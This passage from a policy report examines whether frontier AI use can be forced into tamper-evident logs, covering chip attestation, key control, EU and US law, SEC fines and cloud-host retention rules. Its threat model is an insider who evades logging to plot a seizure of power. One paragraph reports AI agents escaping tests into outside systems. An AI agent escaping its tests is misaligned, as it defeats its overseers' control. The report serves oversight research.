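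In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, but never put this in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account.

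In July 2026 legislators moved to add three measures on chip exports to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By 1 December they were negotiating over parts of four measures, including the Chip Security Act. None had become law by 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an AI safety advocacy group, who gave at least a couple of them up to a 65% chance of becoming law. A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, passed the Senate in May. It would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected from smugglers, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, but would not require any changes to the chips.

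None of these bills would require a chip to check for a log receipt. The Chip Security Act's mechanisms would apply only to exported chips, so they would not cover the executive's American data centre. The bills might still lead manufacturers to build better attestation into their products, which a logging rule could later use.

### Old chips and determined owners

A check built into next year's chips wouldn't cover the chips that companies already own. Some of those could get it through a firmware update, but their owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests that governments could compel them to, or that owners could be required to install the update to keep a warranty or to get easy approval for future purchases. Such incentives should work on a company that wants more chips, but an executive could hold back a few old servers, and attestation wouldn't reveal them. The problem should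 shrink as old hardware fails or becomes too slow for new models, though that would take years.

The executive also has physical possession of the chips. Petrie acknowledges that a firmware check is open to physical attack, but thinks the attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to carry out reliably on thousands of chips. That is reassuring about training a frontier model, but much less so about using one to write a memo. The memo may need only one server with, say, eight chips, and attacking eight chips may be worthwhile even if the attack is too slow and expensive to repeat on thousands.

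The newer designs are meant to make each chip harder to attack. An attacker would have to get past every one of Petrie's embedded blocks without damaging the chip, whereas most security problems require finding only one weakness. A flexHEG enclosure would erase its signing keys when it detected tampering, and could also disable the chip permanently. Its designers want it to withstand even governments, but they expect this could take several years and that early versions may have to compromise on security.

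### Who holds the keys?

Anyone with the right signing keys could get around even perfect hardware. A person with the log's key could issue receipts for entries that don't exist, and a person with the manufacturer's key could approve firmware that no longer requires receipts. If the model's weights are encrypted, the developer, which is the executive's own company, would by default also control the key that decrypts them.

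Dividing the keys would help. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a set fraction of an approved group, such as two-thirds. He would also not let chip manufacturers decide who gets a licence, because they have commercial reasons not to refuse customers, though they could distribute the licences. A chip could require receipts from two logs with different operators, as Chrome does with SCTs. The developer could also share control of the weights key with outsiders.

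An official who runs a model on government machines is harder to stop if his government holds the keys, since a head of state may be able to order the regulator to sign. The flexHEG designers suggest that major decisions could require signatures from several countries. That would protect against one leader, but governments may be reluctant to let foreign states decide whether their military computers run. Executives at companies that design their own AI chips, such as Google, would also have some of the manufacturer's power. Shared control would also have to restrain the key-holders, because anyone who can withhold permission can switch off other people's chips.

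### When the log goes down

A website collects its signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) once and can use them for months, even if the logs that issued them stop responding the next day. A chip needs a new receipt for each request and can't get it in advance, so if the log fails, a chip that refuses to run without a receipt stops within a fraction of a second. A log that is available 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year, which at 100,000 replies a second would mean about 3.2 billion refusals a year.

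Shiina and colleagues don't guarantee availability, because a TEE can't stop the machine's operator from switching it off. CORDE's log keeps copies of its current state on several machines and can commit entries only while a majority of them are working. If too many crash, nobody can restore the log, and a replacement starts with a new key. Chips with the old key stored in hardware would keep refusing requests until somebody securely updated them.

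Hospitals, banks and other customers that rely on AI would probably demand an exception for emergencies. But if chips ran models whenever they couldn't reach the log, the executive could avoid logging by cutting his data centre's connection to it, since he controls the network. Chips could instead accept receipts from any two of several independent logs. This would make accidental outages rarer, and a chip with no connection at all would still refuse to run the model.

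Chips could also hold a small reserve licence for outages. The security processor would store the hashes itself, let the chips work for perhaps an hour, and then refuse further requests until it had delivered them. The executive might get his memo in that hour, but he would have to destroy the server to keep the entry out of the log, and somebody might notice that the server was missing. The reserve would need a strict limit, because he could cause repeated outages.

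Manufacturers have little reason to sell a chip that stops working when someone else's server fails. Petrie thinks they might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. Logging what American companies do with their own models would not open a new market in this way, so a government would probably have to require it.

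## Can a record-keeping law stop unlogged use?

Manufacturers probably won't sell chips that run a model only after the use is logged unless a government requires it. A government could instead order AI companies to log every use of their models and fine those that don't. Such a law would apply to the executive's company, but he could still get an unlogged memo from the model and read it long before anyone noticed the missing entry.

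### Penalties and gates

A law can punish a company afterwards for missing records, as tax law punishes a shop that kept no books. It can also let an authority stop a company beforehand, for example by denying it a licence, a registration or access to a market. Mexico's system of authorised invoices gives its tax authority this kind of power.

A law against running a frontier model without logging it would work like the law against driving without a licence. An unlicensed driver can still start the car, so the police have to find offenders and punish them. Customs officers have more control because they can hold a container at the port until the importer produces the right papers. Unlogged use could be blocked in the same way only if the user needed something that the authority could withhold.

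### Logs of high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act contains detailed logging rules, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the main areas, including recruitment, credit, education, law enforcement and the courts, along with products such as medical devices and lifts. A general-purpose model that helps someone write a strategy memo would normally fall outside these categories.

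*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log has to help people spot dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. The article specifies a minimum record of each use only for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in camera footage against a police database. That record must show when the use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The article doesn't require a copy outside the organisation or any protection against tampering.

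Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to keep them for at least six months. Both duties cover only logs the organisation controls. None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, partly because technical standards were late. According to Legal 500, a system already on the market by the relevant date generally stays exempt until someone significantly changes its design.

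The European Commission's *Article 26* also contains two rules that come closer to blocking use. A public authority must not use a high-risk system that is missing from an EU database, though the authority itself has to check. Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect must ask a judge, or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, for permission, either beforehand or up to 48 hours afterwards. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete the data.

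This is the closest the Act comes to letting someone block a single use, because the judge is independent of the police and the rule covers individual searches. But the software runs whether or not the judge has agreed, and he can refuse only the requests he receives. A police officer who uses the system to look for his former wife, for example, is unlikely to submit one.

### Plans and reports on internal use

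Other rules do cover AI companies' use of their own models. They include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign as a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says all three require developers of frontier models to plan for the risks of internal use, carry out those plans, and report on their safeguards and the remaining risks. Companies often use their strongest models in-house for weeks or months before release. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

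These reports describe models and safeguards. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The safety team could therefore report in good faith that the company logs its employees' queries and reviews suspicious ones, without knowing about the executive's separate copy.

Maheshwari and colleagues also suggest indicators of insider threats, which companies would mostly report to regulators in confidence. A regulator who learned that, say, 12 people could use a model without its safeguards would at least know whom to ask about, though the number would come from the company itself.

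Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, so someone other than the report's author would have to look at the company's practices. An audit could cover individual queries if the auditor examined the logs as well as the plans. But an auditor who didn't know about the executive's server would still miss his query.

| Law or code | What it requires | Does it reach an insider's individual queries? |
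|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs of high-risk systems, kept for at least six months | Sometimes, but general use of a frontier model is normally outside the rules |
| EU code of practice | Plans and risk reports that cover internal use | No, unless the company's own plan includes logging them |
| California's SB 53 | Plans and risk reports that cover internal use | No, with the same exception |
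| New York's RAISE Act | Plans and risk reports that cover internal use | No, with the same exception |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Only if the auditor examines the logs, and only queries in them |

### The European Commission's gate

The European Commission comes closest to being a regulator that could refuse unlogged use. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models, and it can demand documents and test a model itself. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it can then ask a provider to meet its obligations, to reduce a serious risk found in testing, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market.

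A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The same maximum applies to a provider that gives misleading information or refuses access to its model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the provider what it has found and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

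These powers could in principle produce a log of internal use. Suppose the Commission's tests raised a serious concern that insiders could use a model to seize power. The company might offer to log every internal query with an outside operator, and Article 93 would let the Commission make that offer binding. A company that broke its promise would presumably risk its place on the European market. If it had a turnover of $40 billion and earned a fifth of that in Europe, leaving that market would cost it $8 billion a year, much more than the maximum fine of $1.2 billion.

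But a recall would only cut the company off from its European customers. The executive isn't one of them, and his copy in an American data centre would still run. The Commission also couldn't tell whether he had logged a query, because it would receive no information about it. Even the company might face few consequences. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider can claim to have fixed the problem or switched to a different model.

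Lawyers also disagree about whether the Commission can act on an unreleased model. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation, focused on placing products on a market, and that experts have no clear consensus on models still in testing.

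A Commission official gave a narrower account in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. According to the official, the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The executive's model would answer his question without escaping or affecting the EU market.

### Has the Commission used its powers?

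The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a provider or restricted a model as of early December 2026, though it has asked many questions since August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. More than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data had to provide one and describe how they comply with EU copyright rules. Other requests, some to developers of the most advanced models, concerned security, external testing, and the monitoring of models already on the market.

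The pressure grew after AI agents from several companies broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a European Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the Commission opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews described as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). On 6 November it sent both companies more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, then said the Commission could still open investigations (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

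Virkkunen also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She said that companies had sent in reports, but that these were incomplete and the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a registry of software packages. These incidents involved outside organisations that could notice something wrong and complain. If the Commission has trouble counting them, it is unlikely to find a memo that affected no outsider's computer.

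The Commission may also be reluctant to use its strongest power. ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* reported in October that Brussels was not discussing market bans, and that proceedings usually take months or years. An EU official told the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States affects enforcement. The EU's cybersecurity agency had already waited months to test some important models because the American government had temporarily stopped their export. An AI company's chief executive can't give the Commission orders, but a plotter in the American government might be able to pressure it.

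### Wall Street's missing messages

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has much more experience punishing people for missing records. American brokers and investment advisers must preserve their employees' business messages, and firms store those sent through approved channels. But for years many employees, like the executive, left the official record intact and also discussed business on WhatsApp and other apps that their firms didn't record.

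The penalties were large, adding up to about $3.1 billion in the rounds listed here alone. JPMorgan Chase paid $200 million in December 2021, and a further group of banks and brokers brought the total to $2.01 billion the following September (Fortune, 2022). Eleven firms paid $549 million to the SEC and the derivatives regulator in 2023 (Legal Dive). In February 2024 the SEC announced penalties of more than $81 million for 16 firms, and that August 26 firms agreed to pay about $393 million (Bloomberg, 2024). Twelve more were fined $63 million in January 2025 (Cavanaugh, 2025).

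Most of the breaches seem to have come to light because the SEC went looking for them. Legal Dive traces the cases to an initiative the SEC launched in 2021. Investigators found that unrecorded messaging was widespread and that supervisors had told subordinates to use unauthorised apps instead of company email, according to IAPP's *Financial institutions to pay $1.8B fine for use of unauthorized messaging services* (2022). Akin Gump's *SEC Fines 16 Firms More Than $81 Million for Off-Channel Communications* notes that the failures involved employees at several levels of authority. The failures probably also deprived the SEC of evidence in other investigations.

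Some firms reported themselves. Mayer Brown's *WhatsApp All Over Again* (2024) says that in the February 2024 round, one firm that had done so and cooperated paid $1.25 million, while the others paid between $8 million and $16 million. If those figures were the only consideration, a firm facing an $8 million penalty would expect to save money by confessing if it thought its chance of being caught was above about 16% (1.25 ÷ 8). For a $16 million penalty, the threshold would be about 8%. Such a discount can lead firms to report breaches that a regulator would never have found, but only if somebody in charge wants to report them.

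The firms in the February 2024 round agreed to improve their procedures and pay for independent consultants to review them. How much behaviour changed is unclear, because there seems to be no public measurement of how many employees returned to recorded channels. Later fines don't show whether behaviour changed, since they may concern messages sent years earlier. The cases do show that evasion can be widespread despite a record-keeping duty, including among the supervisors who were supposed to prevent it.

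The SEC also had an easier task than a regulator of AI use would have, because a text message has a recipient, and either person's phone may still hold a copy. When the executive uses a model, no other person receives his messages, and he can have the only server that processed the conversation wiped.

### What a fine means to a plotter

The earlier calculation compared the cost of being logged, c, with r × V, the share of acceptors who refuse unlogged use times the value of acceptance. A legal penalty adds another reason to log. Let p be the chance that the authorities discover unlogged use and F the fine. Logging is then the better choice when

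c < r × V + p × F

The executive doesn't need anyone to accept his memo, so r × V is close to zero and the law alone has to deter him from unlogged use.

The Commission could fine the company with a turnover of $40 billion at most 3% of that turnover, or $1.2 billion. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected fine is 0.05 × $1.2 billion = $60 million. A company that could log everything for $20 million should do so, even if it cares only about money. If the chance of discovery were 1%, the expected fine would fall to $12 million, and the company would save money by not logging. Fines can therefore persuade an ordinary company to keep logs, provided that the regulator finds enough breaches.

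The cap on fines can be fairly low for a fast-growing company, because it depends on the previous year's turnover. ZDFheute calculates that 3% of OpenAI's 2025 turnover would be just under €400 million. If the chance of discovery were 5%, the expected fine would be less than €20 million.

The executive's calculation is different because his company pays the fine. If he owns 10% of it, his share of the expected $60 million is $6 million. He may also expect to pay nothing if he wins, since he would then control the courts at home and could threaten a regulator abroad. If he gives himself a 20% chance of success, his expected loss falls to 0.8 × $6 million = $4.8 million. Even if discovery were certain, his expected loss would be only $96 million, which is little to someone who hopes to control a country's budget and army. If the plot fails, he faces prison for the plot itself, so a fine for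 poor record-keeping will hardly affect his decision.

A larger fine wouldn't help much. It would mostly hurt shareholders and employees who knew nothing about the plot, and the executive would still expect to win and escape the fine.

### What the law gives other people

The better argument for a legal duty to keep records is that it would help employees refuse a chief executive who wanted an unlogged copy of a model. The engineer who sets up the copy would not be the one taking power. If no law required logging, the engineer would see only a request for an unusual configuration, which the chief executive could explain with a plausible reason such as confidentiality. A law would let the engineer refuse because the request is illegal, which is much easier than accusing the chief executive of planning a coup.

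An engineer can also report the missing log without knowing what the executive asked the model. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, so an engineer in Europe or elsewhere could report it outside the company. An early report could stop the plot, whereas a fine would come after it had succeeded or failed.

How much this helps depends on how many people know about the copy. Suppose three people know and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If a legal duty and a safe channel raised each person's chance to 15%, the total would rise to about 39%. With ten people at 15% each, it would be about 80%. These figures assume that each person decides independently, which is optimistic, since colleagues often influence one another. If AI systems can do the engineer's job, perhaps nobody besides the executive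 needs to know about the copy, which would leave nobody else to report it.

The Wall Street cases are a reason for caution about relying on whistleblowers. Many employees must have known that colleagues were using unrecorded apps, and some supervisors told their own staff to use them, yet the practice became widespread. But those employees may have thought it harmless. An engineer asked to remove both the safeguards and the log from a powerful model has more reason to worry.

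A law can also give auditors a right to information that the executive would prefer to withhold. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes teams that report directly to the company's board and can check its access controls, logs and monitoring. The company could bring in outside specialists or outsource the whole job. The EU's code already requires signatories to make their board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that the company manages serious risks adequately. But Gomez and colleagues note that external checks still largely miss the internal use of models before release, and they cite concerns about keeping auditors independent in companies run by their founders.

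An auditor can't tell from the logs what is missing from them, so he would do better to start with the company's purchases. If it bought 5,000 servers and can produce logs for 4,990, somebody has to explain what the other ten are doing. The executive could have his engineer claim they are doing some harmless work, but the engineer would then be telling another lie that the auditor could test. If the company rents its servers, the auditor can also ask their owner, who keeps his own records of which machines the company used and for how long.

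## Can cloud hosts refuse to serve models whose use is not logged?

Cloud hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power over the internet and sell access to AI models that other companies have developed. They can tell an auditor who used their servers, and they can also refuse to run anything on them. In June 2026 Amazon began blocking requests for two frontier models unless the customer had agreed to let the developer keep the prompts and replies. This is probably the closest anyone has come to treating unlogged AI use the way Chrome treats unlogged website certificates, which it rejects.

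### The 30-day rule

Many businesses buy AI services under zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term that stops the provider from keeping prompts or replies after it has processed a request. Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models on 9 June. That day it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small number of vetted organisations. It would keep every prompt and reply for these models for 30 days, on its own services and on other companies' platforms. The rule overrode ZDR agreements customers had already signed, with no opt-out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026).

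Anthropic wanted the records to detect cyberattacks and other serious misuse. It argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts. Software that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. For example, a thief with a bank's stolen password may send requests that each look ordinary. Forethought recommended logging internal use for much the same reason, though it was worried about coups.

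Anthropic promised not to train its models on the data and to log each time a person looked at it. If its software flagged an exchange as a possible breach of its rules, Anthropic could keep it for up to two years, according to CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure*.

### How Bedrock blocked a request

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. With earlier Claude models, customers' data stayed inside AWS and Anthropic never saw it.

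Each Bedrock account has a retention mode, a setting that records what the customer permits. AWS's *Data retention* listed three main choices in June. "None" forbade any storage, "default" followed the model's usual policy without giving its developer any data, and "provider_data_share" let AWS store prompts and replies and pass them to the developer. AWS also listed the acceptable modes for each model, and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the only one was "provider_data_share".

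Suppose a bank has set its account's retention mode to "none" and one of its programmers asks Fable 5 to check some code. Bedrock first checks the programmer's project for a retention setting. If there isn't one, it uses the account's setting and returns an error because "none" isn't on Fable 5's list of allowed modes. Fuentes explains in *How to Fix Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Error on Amazon Bedrock* that the request fails before the model processes anything, and that changing the programmer's software won't help. Somebody with authority over the account has to change the retention mode, which takes two commands.

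Like Chrome, Bedrock applied a simple rule before the user received anything, without needing to analyze the request's content. The check took almost no computation, since it only compared a setting with a short list.

The bank could also use the same controls to block logged use. AWS lets an organisation forbid its staff to choose any mode except "none". If the bank did this, nobody there could use Fable 5 through Bedrock, because Bedrock refused unlogged use of the model.

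On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to cut off all users' access to both models, citing a US government export control directive (InfoQ, *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*). Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock. The shutdown showed how quickly a developer can withdraw a model from a host's customers, though it was unrelated to logging.

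### Twelve weeks of pressure

Customers objected at once. Many had chosen Bedrock because it kept their data away from the companies that made the models. Without that separation, regulated firms had to amend contracts and reconsider which workloads they could legally send to the new models. InfoQ quotes a German user who called the rule a "deal breaker", and another who feared his company could no longer process health records lawfully. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, wrote in Securosis' *aws destroyed the value proposition for bedrock* that AWS had gone from a neutral broker to a "passthrough". Microsoft, which sells Claude models on its own cloud, reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the policy.

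In an August risk report, Anthropic called its logging rule essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests, but warned that the rule could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quoted that passage in its coverage of OpenAI, which had decided not to adopt such a rule.

On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its frontier models. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related exchanges while the prompts and replies stay on customer-controlled infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores them on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with the customer's keys. When the software detects a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity, which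 it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI staff see the text only if the customer shares it. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires OpenAI to report.

Anthropic relaxed the rule on 1 September, twelve weeks after it took effect. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which would let customers keep the 30 days of records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with ZDR. Anthropic had designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, took the reversal as a sign that large customers were beginning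 to influence how AI companies design their safety systems.

An example with invented figures shows why one developer can't easily require retention alone. Suppose a bank values Fable 5 at 100, or 85 if its prompts are retained, and values OpenAI's best model at 90 without retention. It switches to OpenAI. If every frontier developer required retention, the bank's best option without it might be an older model worth 50, so it would accept retention and stay with Fable 5. Customers could also avoid the rule by switching to another Anthropic model, since Anthropic didn't apply it to the latest version of its cheaper Opus model, as Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* points out.

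### Who holds the records now

Anthropic still requires at least 30 days' data retention for its covered models on every platform that offers them, apart from temporary zero data retention (ZDR) for eligible customers. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six such models, the newest being Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company added on 9 November. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, ZDR for eligible customers on Bedrock lasts until 31 December 2026.

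Bedrock still blocks requests from accounts that do not permit the logging a model requires, but Anthropic no longer receives the records. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a test on 2 September that required a new mode, "aws_review", in which AWS stores prompts and replies for up to 30 days and analyses them with its own software. AWS staff may read exchanges that the software flags. The modes now rank from "none" through "default" and "aws_review" to the old "provider_data_share", and a customer can use a model only if the account's mode is at or above the model's minimum. A customer who set "provider_data_share" in June can therefore still use Fable 5.2, although AWS no longer sends anything to developers.

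Anthropic began rolling out EFS on 23 November. The cloud host runs the software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. If a scan finds signs of a sophisticated attack, the customer receives an alert with details of the related exchanges and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the data behind it. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that on Bedrock and Google's cloud, the host itself operates the safeguards. Support for Microsoft's platform was still to come.

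| Arrangement on Bedrock | Who holds prompts and replies | Which people can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule, June 2026 | Anthropic, for up to 30 days | Anthropic's reviewers |
| Default by November | AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS staff, if software flags them |
| Temporary ZDR for eligible customers | Nobody | Nobody |
| EFS, early version from 23 November | The customer, for 30 days | The customer's own staff |

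OpenAI may go further. On 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of "private inference", which isolates a customer's data even while the model processes it (凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026)). A provider can't keep its own log of prompts it can't see. The same kind of hardware could run software that logs every request, but customers are paying for privacy, and so far the two companies have competed to offer more of it.

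### Permission to keep a record

Whereas Chrome checks a receipt, Bedrock checked only a setting, which showed that the customer had permitted a record but not that anyone had made one. If AWS's storage failed just after the check, Bedrock could presumably still deliver the reply, and an outsider couldn't discover the missing record. AWS could prevent this by waiting for a confirmed entry before releasing the reply, as CORDE does with outgoing data.

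Even with that change, the public would learn nothing from the records. AWS publishes no fingerprint that outsiders could use to detect deletions, and it normally deletes everything within 30 days. That may be long enough to catch a hacker, but a plotter who asks one question every 31 days would never have two on record at the same time. The monitoring window may be even shorter, since Anthropic hasn't disclosed its length, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). The software also looks mainly for cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, so it might miss a request for advice on which officials to win over.

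Moving logs to storage held by the customer matters most when the suspect runs the customer organization. A minister might, for example, use Fable 5 through his department's Bedrock account to plan an unlawful seizure of power. In June his prompts would have gone to Anthropic, beyond his reach. In the current default mode they would stay with AWS, which answers to neither the minister nor the developer. This is arguably the best arrangement for catching insiders. Under EFS, his own department would hold both the records and the keys, and any alert with useful details would go to a security team that works for him. Anthropic would know that something had triggered an alert, but not what he had asked. It is unclear whether Anthropic or AWS would notice if he had the files deleted early.

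Customers designed EFS to keep outsiders from prying, and it probably does that well for a bank with an honest board. Banks already monitor their employees, and their reviewers are cleared to read confidential material that Anthropic's reviewers can't see. EFS should therefore be quite good at catching misuse by a junior trader, but it offers little protection against the people the reviewers report to.

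An executive at an AI company could get around the 30-day rule more easily. The rule covers the platforms through which customers use the models, but not a copy that an engineer has set up on the company's own servers. Anthropic may well log its employees' use under other rules, but Bedrock doesn't enforce those. The developer can also create exceptions on Bedrock itself. AWS decides with the developer, account by account, who may use a restricted model without retention, then adds "none" to the list of modes the model accepts for that account. An executive could ask for an unlogged account this way, although somebody at AWS would at least know about it.

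Refusing was easy for Bedrock because the rule came from Anthropic, which took most of the blame. AWS would find it harder to enforce a rule aimed at Anthropic's own leaders, because it would have to refuse a company that supplies one of its most important products and spends heavily on its servers.

### What a host can see

AWS can inspect every Bedrock request because it runs the model for its customers. A host can see much less when a developer rents servers and installs its own software. The host knows who pays the bill, how many chips the developer has rented and for how long, and roughly how much electricity and network traffic the chips use. It generally promises not to look at the chips' memory, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) can prevent it from looking.

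Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that this outside view still makes cloud providers useful to regulators. They propose that providers secure AI systems against theft, keep records about their customers, verify what customers say about their work, and act against those who break the rules. Providers already collect much of the information for billing and to keep their machines running. They could use it to estimate how much computing a customer's work has consumed and whether the work is training or inference. A large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while inference usually runs on smaller groups of chips and rises and falls with demand.

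That would help a regulator find an undeclared training run, but the executive's memo would take too few chips to be noticeable in the total, as in compute accounting. His copy of the model would also look like all the company's other inference, because a log entry doesn't change how much power a chip draws or how much data it sends.

A host could learn more by setting conditions in advance. It could require the machines it rents to frontier developers to prove, through remote attestation, that they run approved logging software. Or it could route every reply through its own gateway, which would require a log receipt. CORDE's results suggest that the gateway would add little delay. The executive couldn't remove the gateway, because it would belong to the host.

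Hosts have little reason to insist on this, though. A developer that dislikes the gateway can move to a host without one, as in the earlier example of 100 suppliers, and large developers already use several hosts. Amazon and Google have also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so a dispute that drove it away would cost them money as shareholders. A law that bound every host would remove the fear of losing customers to a less strict competitor, but only in the countries that adopted it.

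### Rules on knowing the customer

American officials have tried to give hosts the more modest duty of identifying their customers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities. He wanted to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks.

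The department published a combined proposal in January 2024. It would have required hosts to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would also have let the government order hosts to restrict or close the accounts of particular customers, or of customers in particular countries. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule.

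Such a rule would make a log more useful, because an investigator can learn little from an entry that lists a shell company. But it would identify the account holder, not the person typing. It would also have applied only to foreigners, so it would not have covered an American executive or official using an American cloud.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Hosts sometimes refuse powerful customers. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

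Microsoft acted without reading the recordings. Smith said the company doesn't open customers' content in such an investigation. It had instead reviewed its own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages, and found support for parts of the newspaper's report, such as the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

A host can therefore turn away a state's intelligence service, and the customer can't overrule it. But the refusal came about seven weeks after the first article, and Microsoft began that investigation because journalists had told it what to look for. In May, it had published an internal review that found no evidence of misuse, and had acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own machines. Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings elsewhere by the time Microsoft acted. The *Guardian*'s sources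 said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

Public pressure, including protests by Microsoft's own employees, also supported the company's decision. A memo that nobody had heard of would not provoke protests. Israel's military also had no authority over an American company, whereas an American official might. Anthropic's request to AWS on 12 June shows how quickly companies may comply when the American government tells them to cut off service. The government could presumably also put pressure on a host that had cut off a government department.

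### When the host and the suspect are the same company

The frontier developers Google, Meta and xAI don't depend on an outside host, because they run their models mainly in data centres they control. Google also rents computing power to others, so its cloud division could refuse an outside developer, but that division reports to the same chief executive as the people who build Google's models. Microsoft and Amazon, the other two large hosts, also develop models.

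OpenAI and Anthropic have relied much more on other companies' machines. OpenAI started with Microsoft and later added Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, while Anthropic has mostly used Amazon and Google. Both have been moving to facilities built for them. OpenAI is developing its Stargate sites with partners, and in November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres with the infrastructure company Fluidstack. An outside landlord or partner may still know something about what happens at each site, but would probably have less control than AWS has over Bedrock.

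An executive whose company rents all its servers could still buy one and have the weights copied to it. The cloud host might see a terabyte leaving its network, since it measures traffic for billing. That alone would hardly look suspicious, because a developer that sells its models through several clouds routinely has to copy the weights between them.

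## Can API clients verify that a provider logs their queries?

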